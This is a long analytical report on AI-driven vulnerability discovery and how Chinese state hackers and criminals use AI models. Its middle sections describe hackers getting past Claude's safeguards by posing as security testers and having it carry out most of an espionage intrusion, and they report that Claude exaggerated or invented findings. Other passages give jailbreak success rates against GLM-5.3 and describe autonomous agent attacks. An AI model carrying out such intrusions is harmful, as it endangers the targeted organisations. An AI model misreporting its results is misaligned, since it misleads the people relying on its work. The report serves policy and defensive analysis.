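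The best evidence dates from 2017, before the rules existed. That year the American security company Recorded Future compared when flaws became public elsewhere with when they appeared in the Ministry of State Security's database. It concluded that the ministry was probably holding back severe flaws while its hackers used them. The ministry later altered some of the dates and removed old data from its website, which suggests that the delays had no innocent explanation.

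### Signs of a stockpile

If the rules supply hackers with new flaws, one might expect Chinese groups to use more zero-days. Microsoft reported in 2022 that they were doing so and thought the rules were a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concluded that earlier fears of stockpiling had probably come true. But Cary and Del Rosso point out that Microsoft had less than a year of data.

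The number of known cases has fallen since then. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* counts 12 zero-days used by Chinese groups in 2023 and five in 2024. China was responsible for ten of the 104 zero-days identified worldwide in 2025 by the time of the analysis. Recorded Future suggests that China is now saving its best flaws for a crisis, but acknowledges that researchers may be missing more attacks.

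Analysts have thus treated both a rise and a fall in zero-day use as signs that the rules help Chinese hackers, so these counts are weak evidence for that claim. Recorded Future has other reasons to suspect a stockpile, such as the growing number of companies that supply State Security and the greater secrecy around Chinese hacking contests.

There is also some evidence that the industry ministry doesn't pass on the flaw reports it receives. CNCERT's database used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. In 2022 it published ten. If the ministry had passed its reports to the makers, CNCERT should have published the flaws once patches appeared. At least one foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry told Cary and Del Rosso that it got no reports from others in return. One company's experience is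 weak evidence, but it is consistent with the drop in published flaws.

The system could still help Chinese defenders. Security companies with access to the reports could program their products to detect attacks on a flaw before a patch exists, which American companies usually can't do. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that Chinese companies have this access.

### The flaws that AI finds

360 said in June that its flaw-finding system had discovered 3,432 vulnerabilities. By 360's account, The Straits Times reports, Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, or 3 per cent. The confirmation means that the government has seen at least those 105, but it is little guide to the rest. Recorded Future names 360 among the companies that supply flaws directly to the state.

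This would also fit the company's stated views. In 2017 its chief executive called vulnerabilities "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". In June Zhou described AI that finds vulnerabilities as a national asset, useful both for protecting infrastructure and for gaining an advantage in attacks.

Z.ai's count is easier to check. The company reported 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and SC Media lists operating systems, browser engines and network protocols among the affected software. Few of the flaws were public at first, but fixes to open-source software are public, so outsiders can check more of Z.ai's claims as maintainers fix the code. 360 has offered no comparable way to check its findings.

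The two companies may have searched different kinds of software, so their totals don't show which is better at finding flaws. But the 3,432 flaws that 360 claims are about 1.8 times the combined minimum that all 151 of State Security's supporting companies had to submit in 2023. If 360's claim is even roughly true, AI could greatly increase the number of flaws the state can collect.

How useful the collection is for attack depends on how many of the flaws remain unrepaired. A simple formula gives the number at any one time:

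unrepaired flaws ≈ new reports per year × average repair time in years

If the companies submit their minimum of 1,955 reports a year and repairs take nine days, the time Cary and Del Rosso cite for 2018 and 2019, about 48 reported flaws are unrepaired at any time. If repairs take 90 days, the number rises to about 480, and if AI also multiplies the reports by ten, to about 4,800. These figures are only illustrations, since the real number of reports is unknown and some may arrive after a patch. But AI is increasing both the number of reports and the repair time, because models find flaws faster and maintainers can't keep up.

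### How Z.ai can warn foreign maintainers

To get a flaw in Linux repaired, Z.ai has to give unpublished details to programmers outside China. The 2021 rules seem to allow this. Recorded Future describes them as banning disclosure to foreign entities, but Duan and Xie list an exception for the product's provider, and the natural reading seems to be that the maintainers of an open-source project count as its provider.

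The exception is narrow and does not clearly cover a foreign security company that might check the finding, or a foreign government's emergency team. It may not cover the private mailing list that openEuler tried to join either. The Linux distributors on that list provide products that contain the flaw, but a regulator could argue that they did not make the faulty part.

The rules do not stop Z.ai from telling the Chinese government as well. If Z.ai uses the faulty component in one of its own products, it probably has to report the flaw, and after the Log4j case a cautious Chinese company might report other flaws too. A notice from Z.ai is still useful to a foreign maintainer, who should repair the flaw quickly because the industry ministry may already know about it.

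### Whether to repair a flaw or keep it

Beijing has good reason to want flaws fixed in software that only Chinese organisations use. When both countries use the software, a fix also removes a way for China to break into American networks, but keeping the flaw secret leaves Chinese users exposed if someone else finds it.

AI makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret, because a rival's model may find it too. If there is a 2 per cent chance each month that someone else finds a secret flaw and gets it repaired, the flaw has a 78 per cent chance of lasting a year. If better models raise the monthly chance to 20 per cent, the flaw's chance of lasting a year falls to 7 per cent. Che argues in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* that flaws are becoming so plentiful that countries will gain more from repairing them quickly than from hoarding them.

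China has trouble repairing software flaws quickly. In October 2026 two critical flaws became public in PHP, a programming language used by some 70 per cent of the world's websites. Official Chinese databases issued warnings, and Tencent and Alibaba alerted customers within hours. The Tribune reports that 360 made its AI flaw-finding agent free for companies. But a week later China had patched only 4 per cent of its exposed services, compared with over a quarter in the United States. About three-quarters of the PHP installations that researchers could identify in China used outdated versions, which probably made repairs harder.

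Slow patching weakens Beijing's defensive argument for the rules, since learning of a flaw early helps little if nobody installs the fix. It may also give Beijing a defensive reason to keep flaws secret, because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, and a country that updates slowly stays exposed for longer afterwards.

Recorded Future expects China to become more willing to use flaws in Western software as it replaces that software at home, because it will have less to lose if others find the same flaws. The alliance between 360 and Chinese makers of operating systems and chips could therefore make China safer while giving it less reason to help repair the software other countries use.

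The United States also chooses whether to disclose flaws or keep them, and it keeps some. Its agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh public safety against a flaw's value for spying or war. Recorded Future says the process generally favours disclosure, but outsiders can't check how often because the agencies don't reveal the flaws they keep. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, discusses a later Atlantic Council report that urged the United States to improve its supply of exploits to stay competitive with China.

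The main difference is that American agencies find flaws themselves, buy them or receive them voluntarily, while China can require makers to report them. Voluntary reporting can still give a government a head start, as it did with the cryptography weaknesses.

### The campaign that used Claude

State-linked hackers can also use a model during the attack itself. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The campaign targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

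The hackers built an agent system around Claude Code and got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be security professionals testing a client's defences. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It explored the targets' networks, found and exploited weaknesses, stole passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in only at a few decision points.

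The group got into only a few of its targets, mostly with freely available tools. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its work. The campaign is good evidence that a model can run much of an intrusion, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can discover new flaws. It also took place seven months before Mythos Preview appeared.

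Anthropic could observe the campaign because Claude is a closed model, so its account of what Claude did is fairly reliable. Outsiders still have to take the company's word for who was responsible.

### The use of Chinese models

In August 2026 TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. It had obtained scripts and logs that showed hackers using DeepSeek's models at several stages of an attack. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, called DeepSeek "the AI of choice for Chinese hackers" because it is fairly powerful and refuses few requests. He said American models are also in demand but take more effort to trick.

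The table shows cases from NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg report, and from Infosecurity Magazine.

| Group | What it used AI for | Model | Link to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimfengxi | Writing exploits | DeepSeek | Affiliated, according to TeamT5 |
| Huapi | Attacking a Taiwanese company's email | A Chinese model, probably DeepSeek | Affiliated, according to TeamT5 |
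| Teleboyi | Collecting 1,000 internet addresses and mapping a company's domains | DeepSeek | Affiliated, according to TeamT5 |
| Slime22 | Moving through a Taiwanese technology company's network | Claude Code | Not stated |
| Possibly Earth Lamia | Stealing passwords and exploring a network | Claude Code, through a reseller | Suspected, with low confidence in the group's identity |
| A seller of hacking software | Decrypting messages stolen from a Western think tank | ChatGPT | One customer's activity overlaps with that of a group the US government calls state-backed |

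The logs are solid evidence that hackers used DeepSeek. The doubling of attacks is weaker evidence of what AI contributed, because the groups may also have hired more people, or TeamT5 may have become better at detecting attacks. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the hackers had used.

In another case, hackers used American and Chinese models together. In June, researchers at the company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong with stolen source code, attack scripts and the hackers' own logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the hackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro to rework exploits, plan ways around defences and create fake login pages. They broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan, among other targets. The report calls the hackers Chinese but doesn't connect them to a particular government agency.

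Attribution is even less certain for an AI-run campaign against organisations in Taiwan that became public in August. Several agents researched targets at the same time, and when one line of attack failed, another agent looked for a new one. The investigators could not identify the model. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* rates a contractor with state ties or a patriotic hacker as the most likely culprit, and a state-sponsored group as almost as likely. Only one company had analysed the evidence in detail, and no other company had confirmed a link to a Chinese agency.

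These cases show that hackers use whatever works, but they don't establish that Chinese hackers have moved from American models to Chinese ones. The known cases probably understate the use of Chinese models, because an open-weight model can run on the hackers' own computers, where the developer can't see how it is used. Researchers learn of such use mainly when hackers make mistakes, such as leaving a server open. Dakota Cary, who co-wrote *Sleight of hand*, told Infosecurity Magazine that these models run "well beyond anyone's oversight". Lee (2026) similarly argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

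The hackers' choices also show that they depend little on the strongest models. TeamT5's researchers had seen no incidents involving Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. A cheap model that doesn't refuse is good enough for writing scripts and collecting addresses, and China already has several. But Slime22 and the suspected Earth Lamia hackers used Claude to move through a network, a task on which Chinese models have trailed in tests. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that Chinese hackers may still need American models for the harder parts of an attack.

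None of these reports describes state hackers using GLM-5.3 or 360's tools, or links an attack to a flaw on either company's list. They may well be using these tools and flaws, since the 2021 rules and the companies' ties to the state make it easy. But Colin Ferris of the security company Silverfort warns against confusing what researchers have seen in one operation with what they assume about the Chinese state's abilities.

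### Beijing's reply

DeepSeek, the Chinese embassy in Washington and the foreign ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about TeamT5's findings. Chinese officials have mostly answered such accusations with accusations of their own. Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, said in September that some countries publish misleading tests of AI models to discredit their rivals' technology. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that Wang also accused these countries of seeking "technological hegemony" through export controls. Wang named no country, but the description fits the United States.

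In his September warning about Mythos, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also wrote that some countries and organisations can now find flaws quickly and in large numbers. He called this the industrialisation of vulnerabilities, according to Martin. American agencies' interest in Mythos gives him some reason for concern. But his ministry has been collecting flaws from private companies for years, and companies such as 360 can now use AI to supply it with more.

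## How the race spreads hacking capability

When the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, anyone could download them, including criminals and governments with no part in the rivalry between China and the United States. Z.ai's attempt to catch up with Anthropic gave much of the world a model nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Anthropic's partners had less than five months to prepare for this, and some used the time better than others.

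### From a stolen exploit to a public model

Hacking tools spread between rivals long before AI. In 2021 the Israeli security company Check Point concluded that APT31, a Chinese state-linked group, had copied a Windows exploit built by the Equation Group, which many researchers believe is part of the NSA. APT31 had obtained the American code by 2014, possibly by catching it in use on a network, and had used its copy, known as Jian, since at least 2015. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017.

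The Americans had not published the exploit that Jian copied, so secrecy alone does not stop a capability from spreading. But Jian went to one group, worked on one flaw and became useless on every computer with Microsoft's patch. A single patch cannot make a model useless, because the model can look for another flaw.

Nor can the developer recall the weights, which is why UK AISI calls the risk of misuse from an open-weight release "persistent and irreversible".

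### Safeguards on a downloaded model

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and also trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The training to refuse comes with the weights, though UK AISI warns that users can often reverse it easily. Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, but most of that work could not restrict people who run their own copies.

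The refusals were also weak to begin with. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even at the lower rate, a user who made three independent attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.36³).

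Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, but other testers had similar results. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks Irregular gave it. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after being asked again a few times. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits.

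Stronger refusals would still have some value. An expert could remove them by retraining the model, but a beginner might not know how or might not have the hardware. GLM-5.3's safeguards are so weak that a beginner can get around them without retraining the model.

### What an attack costs

Open models are also cheap. A full attempt at UK AISI's simulated network costs about half as much with GLM-5.2 as with Claude Opus 4.6. A better comparison uses only tasks that both models solved every time, since a cheap attempt that fails is worth little. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the Chinese models through other providers, so its actual costs may have been different.

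A saving of about $40 per attempt will hardly affect whether a gang attacks a particular company, but it matters more to someone who wants to try thousands of targets and expects most attempts to fail. A thousand full attempts would cost $85,000 with Opus, $46,000 with GLM-5.2 and $1,190 with DeepSeek's model, although DeepSeek's model doesn't get as far.

Privacy may matter more to criminals than price, because no provider can watch or ban them when they run a model themselves. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any one task, such as finding new flaws. A private model could help with many tasks at once, and a gang could supervise teams of AI agents as they break into networks and expand their access. Criminals used to sell one another malicious models, stolen access keys and tricks for getting around safeguards.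 Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that they can now build their own versions with GLM-5.2.

### A head start of 143 days

The defenders' head start began with the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. Axios reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to release the weights two weeks later, on 28 August. Counting to that date, defenders had 143 days. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June had only 87 days, far less than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic then expected.

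Defenders kept some of their head start after 28 August because GLM-5.3 was still months behind the best closed models, but from then on they had to assume that an attacker might have a similar tool.

A flaw is closed in time if

head start ≥ time to find + time to check + time to repair + time to install

143 days could be plenty of time for a Glasswing member to fix its own product. If it needed three weeks to find and check a flaw, two weeks to repair it, and a month to get customers to install the new version, the work would take 65 days and leave 78 to spare. An organisation that joined in June would have had 22 days to spare.

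*Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, a May article in The Indian Express, puts the average repair time for serious flaws at two weeks. That figure is probably too low, because it can include only flaws already repaired. At the time, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

The schedule was much tighter for open-source software. If a flaw used all 135 days that Anthropic's disclosure policy normally allows (90, then another 45), Anthropic would have had to find, check and report it by 15 April. Anthropic had started searching a few weeks before its announcement, which helped, but it could not report thousands of flaws that fast.

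### How well defenders used the time

The table tracks the open-source flaws that Anthropic found, from its announcement to early November. The May figures come from a post on the Openwall mailing list that quotes Anthropic's dashboard. The September figures come from Garrity's review for VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The November figures come from KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checks VulnCheck's work against Anthropic's numbers.

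| Date | Days since 7 April | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 45 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | about 154 | 26,153 | about 2,500 | 421 |
| 2 November | 209 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Soon after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, fewer than one in ten of the possible flaws on Anthropic's list had reached anyone who could repair them. Anthropic had been sending out about 16 reports a day. At that rate, it would have needed more than four years to report the whole list.

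VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) judges the November numbers harshly. Anthropic's public list contained 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. That left 5,276 real and distinct flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The list marked 217 of these, about 4 per cent, as fixed and 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Anthropic had yet to report the other 193.

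KIberblick shows that this share is too low. The figure of 217 covers only flaws listed as "fixed", while Anthropic knew of published patches for 629, including some from maintainers who never answered its report. Counting all 629 raises the share to about 12 per cent. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and ends its article with an advertisement for its products, which may explain the article's tone.

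More importantly, the list leaves out what Glasswing members repaired in their own software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch a flaw without saying how they found it. Mozilla tested Mythos Preview on Firefox and fixed 271 flaws in a single release, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Companies with their own security staff therefore seem to have used the head start far better than open-source projects did.

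The main obstacle for open-source projects was a shortage of people. Somebody has to confirm each finding is real before a maintainer spends time on it. By November, outside security companies had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings. They judged 94.2 per cent of these valid, but Anthropic's definition of "valid" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

Maintainers also rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude classed 91.5 per cent as critical or high in severity, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet, rejected 19 of the 34 reports that came through Anthropic's scanner because they did not describe vulnerabilities. He confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and had yet to assess the other nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports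 of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, where attackers can also read them.

A longer head start would have helped only a little without more people to check and fix flaws. In the eight weeks between the last two rows of the table, projects patched another 208 flaws, while Anthropic's list of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000. Many of the new entries may be false or trivial, but GLM-5.3 can search the same public code. Other people also find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

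### When the patch helps the attacker

Publishing a fix for a security flaw can help an attacker who has a capable model. Open-source projects often publish fixes in their code days or weeks before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this "patch gap" in Firefox, which has about 200 million users.

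Researchers from Epoch AI told GLM-5.3 which version of Firefox to attack and let it read the changes Mozilla had published since. The model picked out the security fixes by itself, worked out which flaws they repaired, and combined several of those flaws into an attack. Opening a malicious page would have exposed any file on the user's computer, along with saved passwords. The model succeeded against six recent releases of Firefox, using about $1,000 of computing.

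*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian article on GLM-5.3's attacks on the Firefox browser, reports that each attack took between 12 and 48 hours to develop. GLM-5.3 needs at least ten large chips. Renting ten for 48 hours costs $960 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, which a small criminal group could plausibly afford.

In addition to the published fixes, each attack needed an unpublished flaw to escape the browser's protective sandbox, and GLM-5.3 rediscovered the same flaw every time. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so a later attacker would need a different one. The same method failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on the attempt.

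Still, the head start has limits. Mozilla had been among those who used it best, yet in the experiment a cheaper open model broke every release the researchers tried between mid-September and late October. Mozilla can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Many other organisations are slow to install updates that are already available, as happened with the PHP flaws in China.

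### Recorded misuse

Hackers use Chinese open-weight models, though the known cases are less dramatic than the tests. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who directed attacks through the messaging app Telegram. An agent system built on a DeepSeek model scanned for targets, exploited flaws and stole data. In this case, the open model provided help that American and other Western services had refused to give.

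*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas at Austin, examines a session log that seems to come from the same operation. The agent needed only one prompt from a person to look for targets and launch exploits. When it could not get into one kind of software, it compared ten other product families to see which had more exposed installations. Ordinary, careful configuration of the targets was still enough to stop it.

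The attack on Taiwan's government did far more damage. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, the Israeli company Dream found that suspected Chinese hackers had used open-source AI in a system that corrected its own mistakes during the operation. TechRadar reports that in four days they took control of 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records, then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Tenable notes that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on 13 August without blaming any state.

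Some of the tools in that attack were freely available agent software that could coordinate up to eight agents at once. The model has not been identified, so the case doesn't show that a Chinese one was used. It could not have been a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, because that model's weights were not yet public. The clearest evidence of repeated use of Chinese models comes from TeamT5, which has found state-affiliated groups using DeepSeek's models.

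Broader statistics give little sign of a wave of attacks so far. Patrick Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of recorded vulnerabilities rose sharply in the first half of 2026 but the number that attackers exploited did not. Of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic by early November, VulnCheck knew of two that attackers had exploited. But Garrity's figures predate GLM-5.3's release, and VulnCheck's count leaves out the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not yet published. An attack using a private copy of a model may also leave no sign that AI was used.

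In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes how the autumn tested his view that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. He had expected more incidents but no sudden change in the level of danger, and had pointed out that little visibly happened in the month after GLM-5.3's release. "Black October" followed, with a rush of critical flaws in PHP, GitLab and other widely used software and a rise in reported hacks.

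Lambert largely stands by his argument but is now nervous about it. He thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive change that the whole software industry has to make quickly. The October disclosures are weak evidence either way, because flaws usually become public when someone is trying to get them fixed. Failures of public services would be much stronger evidence that he was wrong.

Criminals' lack of skill is one reason the damage has been limited. Baker told Axios in June that much of the AI-made malware researchers had seen was poor, and that most criminals did not yet know how to use AI to greatly expand their attacks. Even someone with a working exploit, such as the Firefox attack, would still have to lure people to the page and make money from what it stole. Better models will help with these steps too, so these obstacles are likely to shrink.

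### What defenders gain

Z.ai presents GLM-5.3 as a help to defenders. It argues that a few closed companies should not control advanced tools, and that open-source developers and small security teams should have them too. The company wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield." Anthropic's researchers criticise the release but accept that the model can help defenders.

Downloadable models most benefit people outside the American programmes, including Chinese companies and most small companies. They can also use these models to search confidential code without sending it to anyone else.

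Even people with access to the best closed models sometimes need an open one. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests, including one to scan a piece of software called OpenWorker. It compares these refusals with Hugging Face's experience in July.

Z.ai also lets maintainers of open-source projects have a GLM model scan their code for free. Anthropic started a similar service on 8 October, eight weeks after Z.ai. Whether or not Z.ai's offer prompted this, maintainers can now get free scans from companies in both countries, but they then have to deal with the results. Anthropic's scanner and related searches had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October, and the company sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

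One careful report is probably worth more to an overworked maintainer than dozens of doubtful ones, so checking findings before reporting them could make scanning more useful. KIberblick, a smaller project that runs its own AI search for flaws, checks every finding and includes evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It says it has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects and that 80 per cent of those flaws now have fixes, but a few well-chosen projects may respond faster than the 680 that Anthropic contacted.

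Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. A hospital also has to wait for software makers' patches and install them without interrupting care.

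A free model like GLM-5.3 helps some defenders much more than others. A software maker with good engineers can use it to find and fix flaws in its code before attackers find them. Organisations with old systems and few technical staff gain little from it, and their attackers can also use it for free. Its release probably left these organisations worse off, at least until their suppliers catch up.

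### Whether the race caused the spread

Progress in AI would have spread this capability even without a contest between China and the United States. Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general gains, and UK AISI saw a similarly large jump from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month. Two American companies reached this level at almost the same time, before any Chinese company did.

Rivalry may have helped an open-weight model approach Mythos Preview's hacking ability sooner. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks and presented it as a challenge to the restrictions on access to Mythos. UK AISI's measurements allow a rough estimate of how much sooner this happened. For most of 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in hacking. With the same lag, an open model at the level of Mythos Preview would have appeared between October 2026 and February 2027. GLM-5.3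 came close to that level in late August, about six weeks to five months earlier.

Rivalry may not explain all of that difference. Better training methods, or learning from American models' answers, could also have shortened the lag. But Chinese and American companies were already competing in 2025, so without rivalry the lag might have been longer than ten months.

Z.ai's decision to publish its model's weights mattered more for the spread of hacking capability, and rivalry between states does not explain that decision well. A government that wanted an advantage over the United States would have reason to keep its best hacking model secret. The company 360, whose founder talks most openly about matching American power, gives its flaw-finding tool only to selected partners. Z.ai released its weights to everyone, including American companies and intelligence agencies.

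Commercial reasons better explain why Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. The Straits Times notes that open-weight models have become popular with companies worldwide because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and DeepSeek was already publishing the weights of its main models before Mythos existed. Without the race, Chinese companies would probably have kept publishing their weights, and one of those models would eventually have become good at hacking. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, China would still have had a capable model for its own defence, and criminals elsewhere would have had to wait until another developer released one or someone stole the weights.

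## How Beijing and Washington try to control the spread

Seven weeks after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI that finds software flaws or writes malicious code. Chinese officials had complained over the summer that Americans kept such technology to themselves, and they now wanted a say in who could get Chinese AI with the same abilities. Washington threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, but it cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

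### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai itself imposed the first restriction. The company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, gave selected security partners access, and released the weights two weeks later. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) takes these dates from the US government. In a November report for Bloomberg, Ding and Anderson write that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights.

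Anthropic also began with a small group, but it still chooses who may use its strongest models, whereas Z.ai's restriction expired after two weeks. Maintainers had needed about that long, on average, to fix the serious flaws they had repaired by May, and users must then install the patch. An organisation that first heard from Z.ai on 14 August could hardly have finished patching by 28 August.

The delay did give Z.ai time to cancel the release if its partners discovered something alarming. A longer trial would have made this option more valuable, since outside testers were still finding out in October what the model could do to a browser.

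### What the October draft would ban

Since 2001 the Chinese government has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* ("Announcement 48") (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* ("Revising the technology export catalogue, part one") (2026).

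The table shows the main AI entries, based on the list in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

| Field | Export ban | Export licence |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacking** | AI that generates malicious code or alters it to escape detection | AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |
| **Training data** | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data" |
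| **Agents** | High-performing agents for defence, core government or critical infrastructure | Other agents above certain levels of skill |
| **Large models** | None | Weights and other core technology of models above any of three thresholds |
| **Hardware** | None | Some AI and memory chip designs, and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

One of the two hacking entries is a ban, which covers only malicious-code technology that meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The other would require a licence for technology for finding vulnerabilities because, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain, it serves both defence and attack.

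This distinction is easier to apply to a specialised product than to a general model. 360's Tulongfeng searches for flaws, so 360 would probably need a licence to send the technology abroad if it met the benchmarks. GLM-5.3 uses the same weights to find a flaw and to write the exploit. If regulators classed a later model as malicious-code technology because it could write exploits, Z.ai could not publish its weights. The easier procedures that MOFCOM has promised apply only to technology that needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

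The training-data entries could also affect security companies. China's internet regulator defines "important data" broadly, as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A collection of unrepaired flaws could plausibly qualify. A model trained on it would then need a licence even if the data never left China.

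An exception applies when important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data. For a model trained on 35 trillion tokens, the limit would be 35 billion. The developer must also take security measures, prevent the model from reproducing the data, and show that the data did not substantially improve core research abilities in its field.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 under the three thresholds

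A large model would need a licence if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked in the global top ten at the time of export. The controls would cover weights, source code, architecture, intermediate versions saved during training, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **10²⁶ training operations** | Below, by current estimates | Far below, by a rough calculation |
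| **Two trillion parameters** | Above, with 2.8 trillion | Below, with 0.753 trillion |
| **Global top ten** | Possible | Possible, especially in hacking |
| **Weights already public** | Yes | Yes |

Z.ai has not published enough information to calculate GLM-5.3's training exactly, but the approximation used for Meituan's LongCat gives an idea. With 40 billion active parameters and the same 35 trillion tokens, training would take

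6 × 40 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a twelfth of the threshold. Z.ai would have needed more than 400 trillion tokens to reach it.

The parameter test covers more Chinese models. ChinaTalk counts four since mid-2024 with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The test suits mixture-of-experts models better than a count of operations does, because that count understates how capable these models are. But a developer could avoid the test by keeping a model just below two trillion parameters.

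Neither number measures hacking ability. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold but completed no exploits in the British and American tests. GLM-5.3, which is little more than a quarter of its size, completed 50 in Anthropic's tests. A licence requirement based only on size would therefore have applied to Kimi K3 but not to GLM-5.3, the more dangerous model.

The top-ten test could correct this, because it also counts specialised abilities. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had in government tests, so it might well have made a top ten for hacking. But the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts. It also allows rankings by use, safety or training efficiency, and ChinaTalk points out that a model in any of these top tens might need a licence. A developer might not know in advance whether its model was covered, especially since a rival's release could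 change the ranking the next day.

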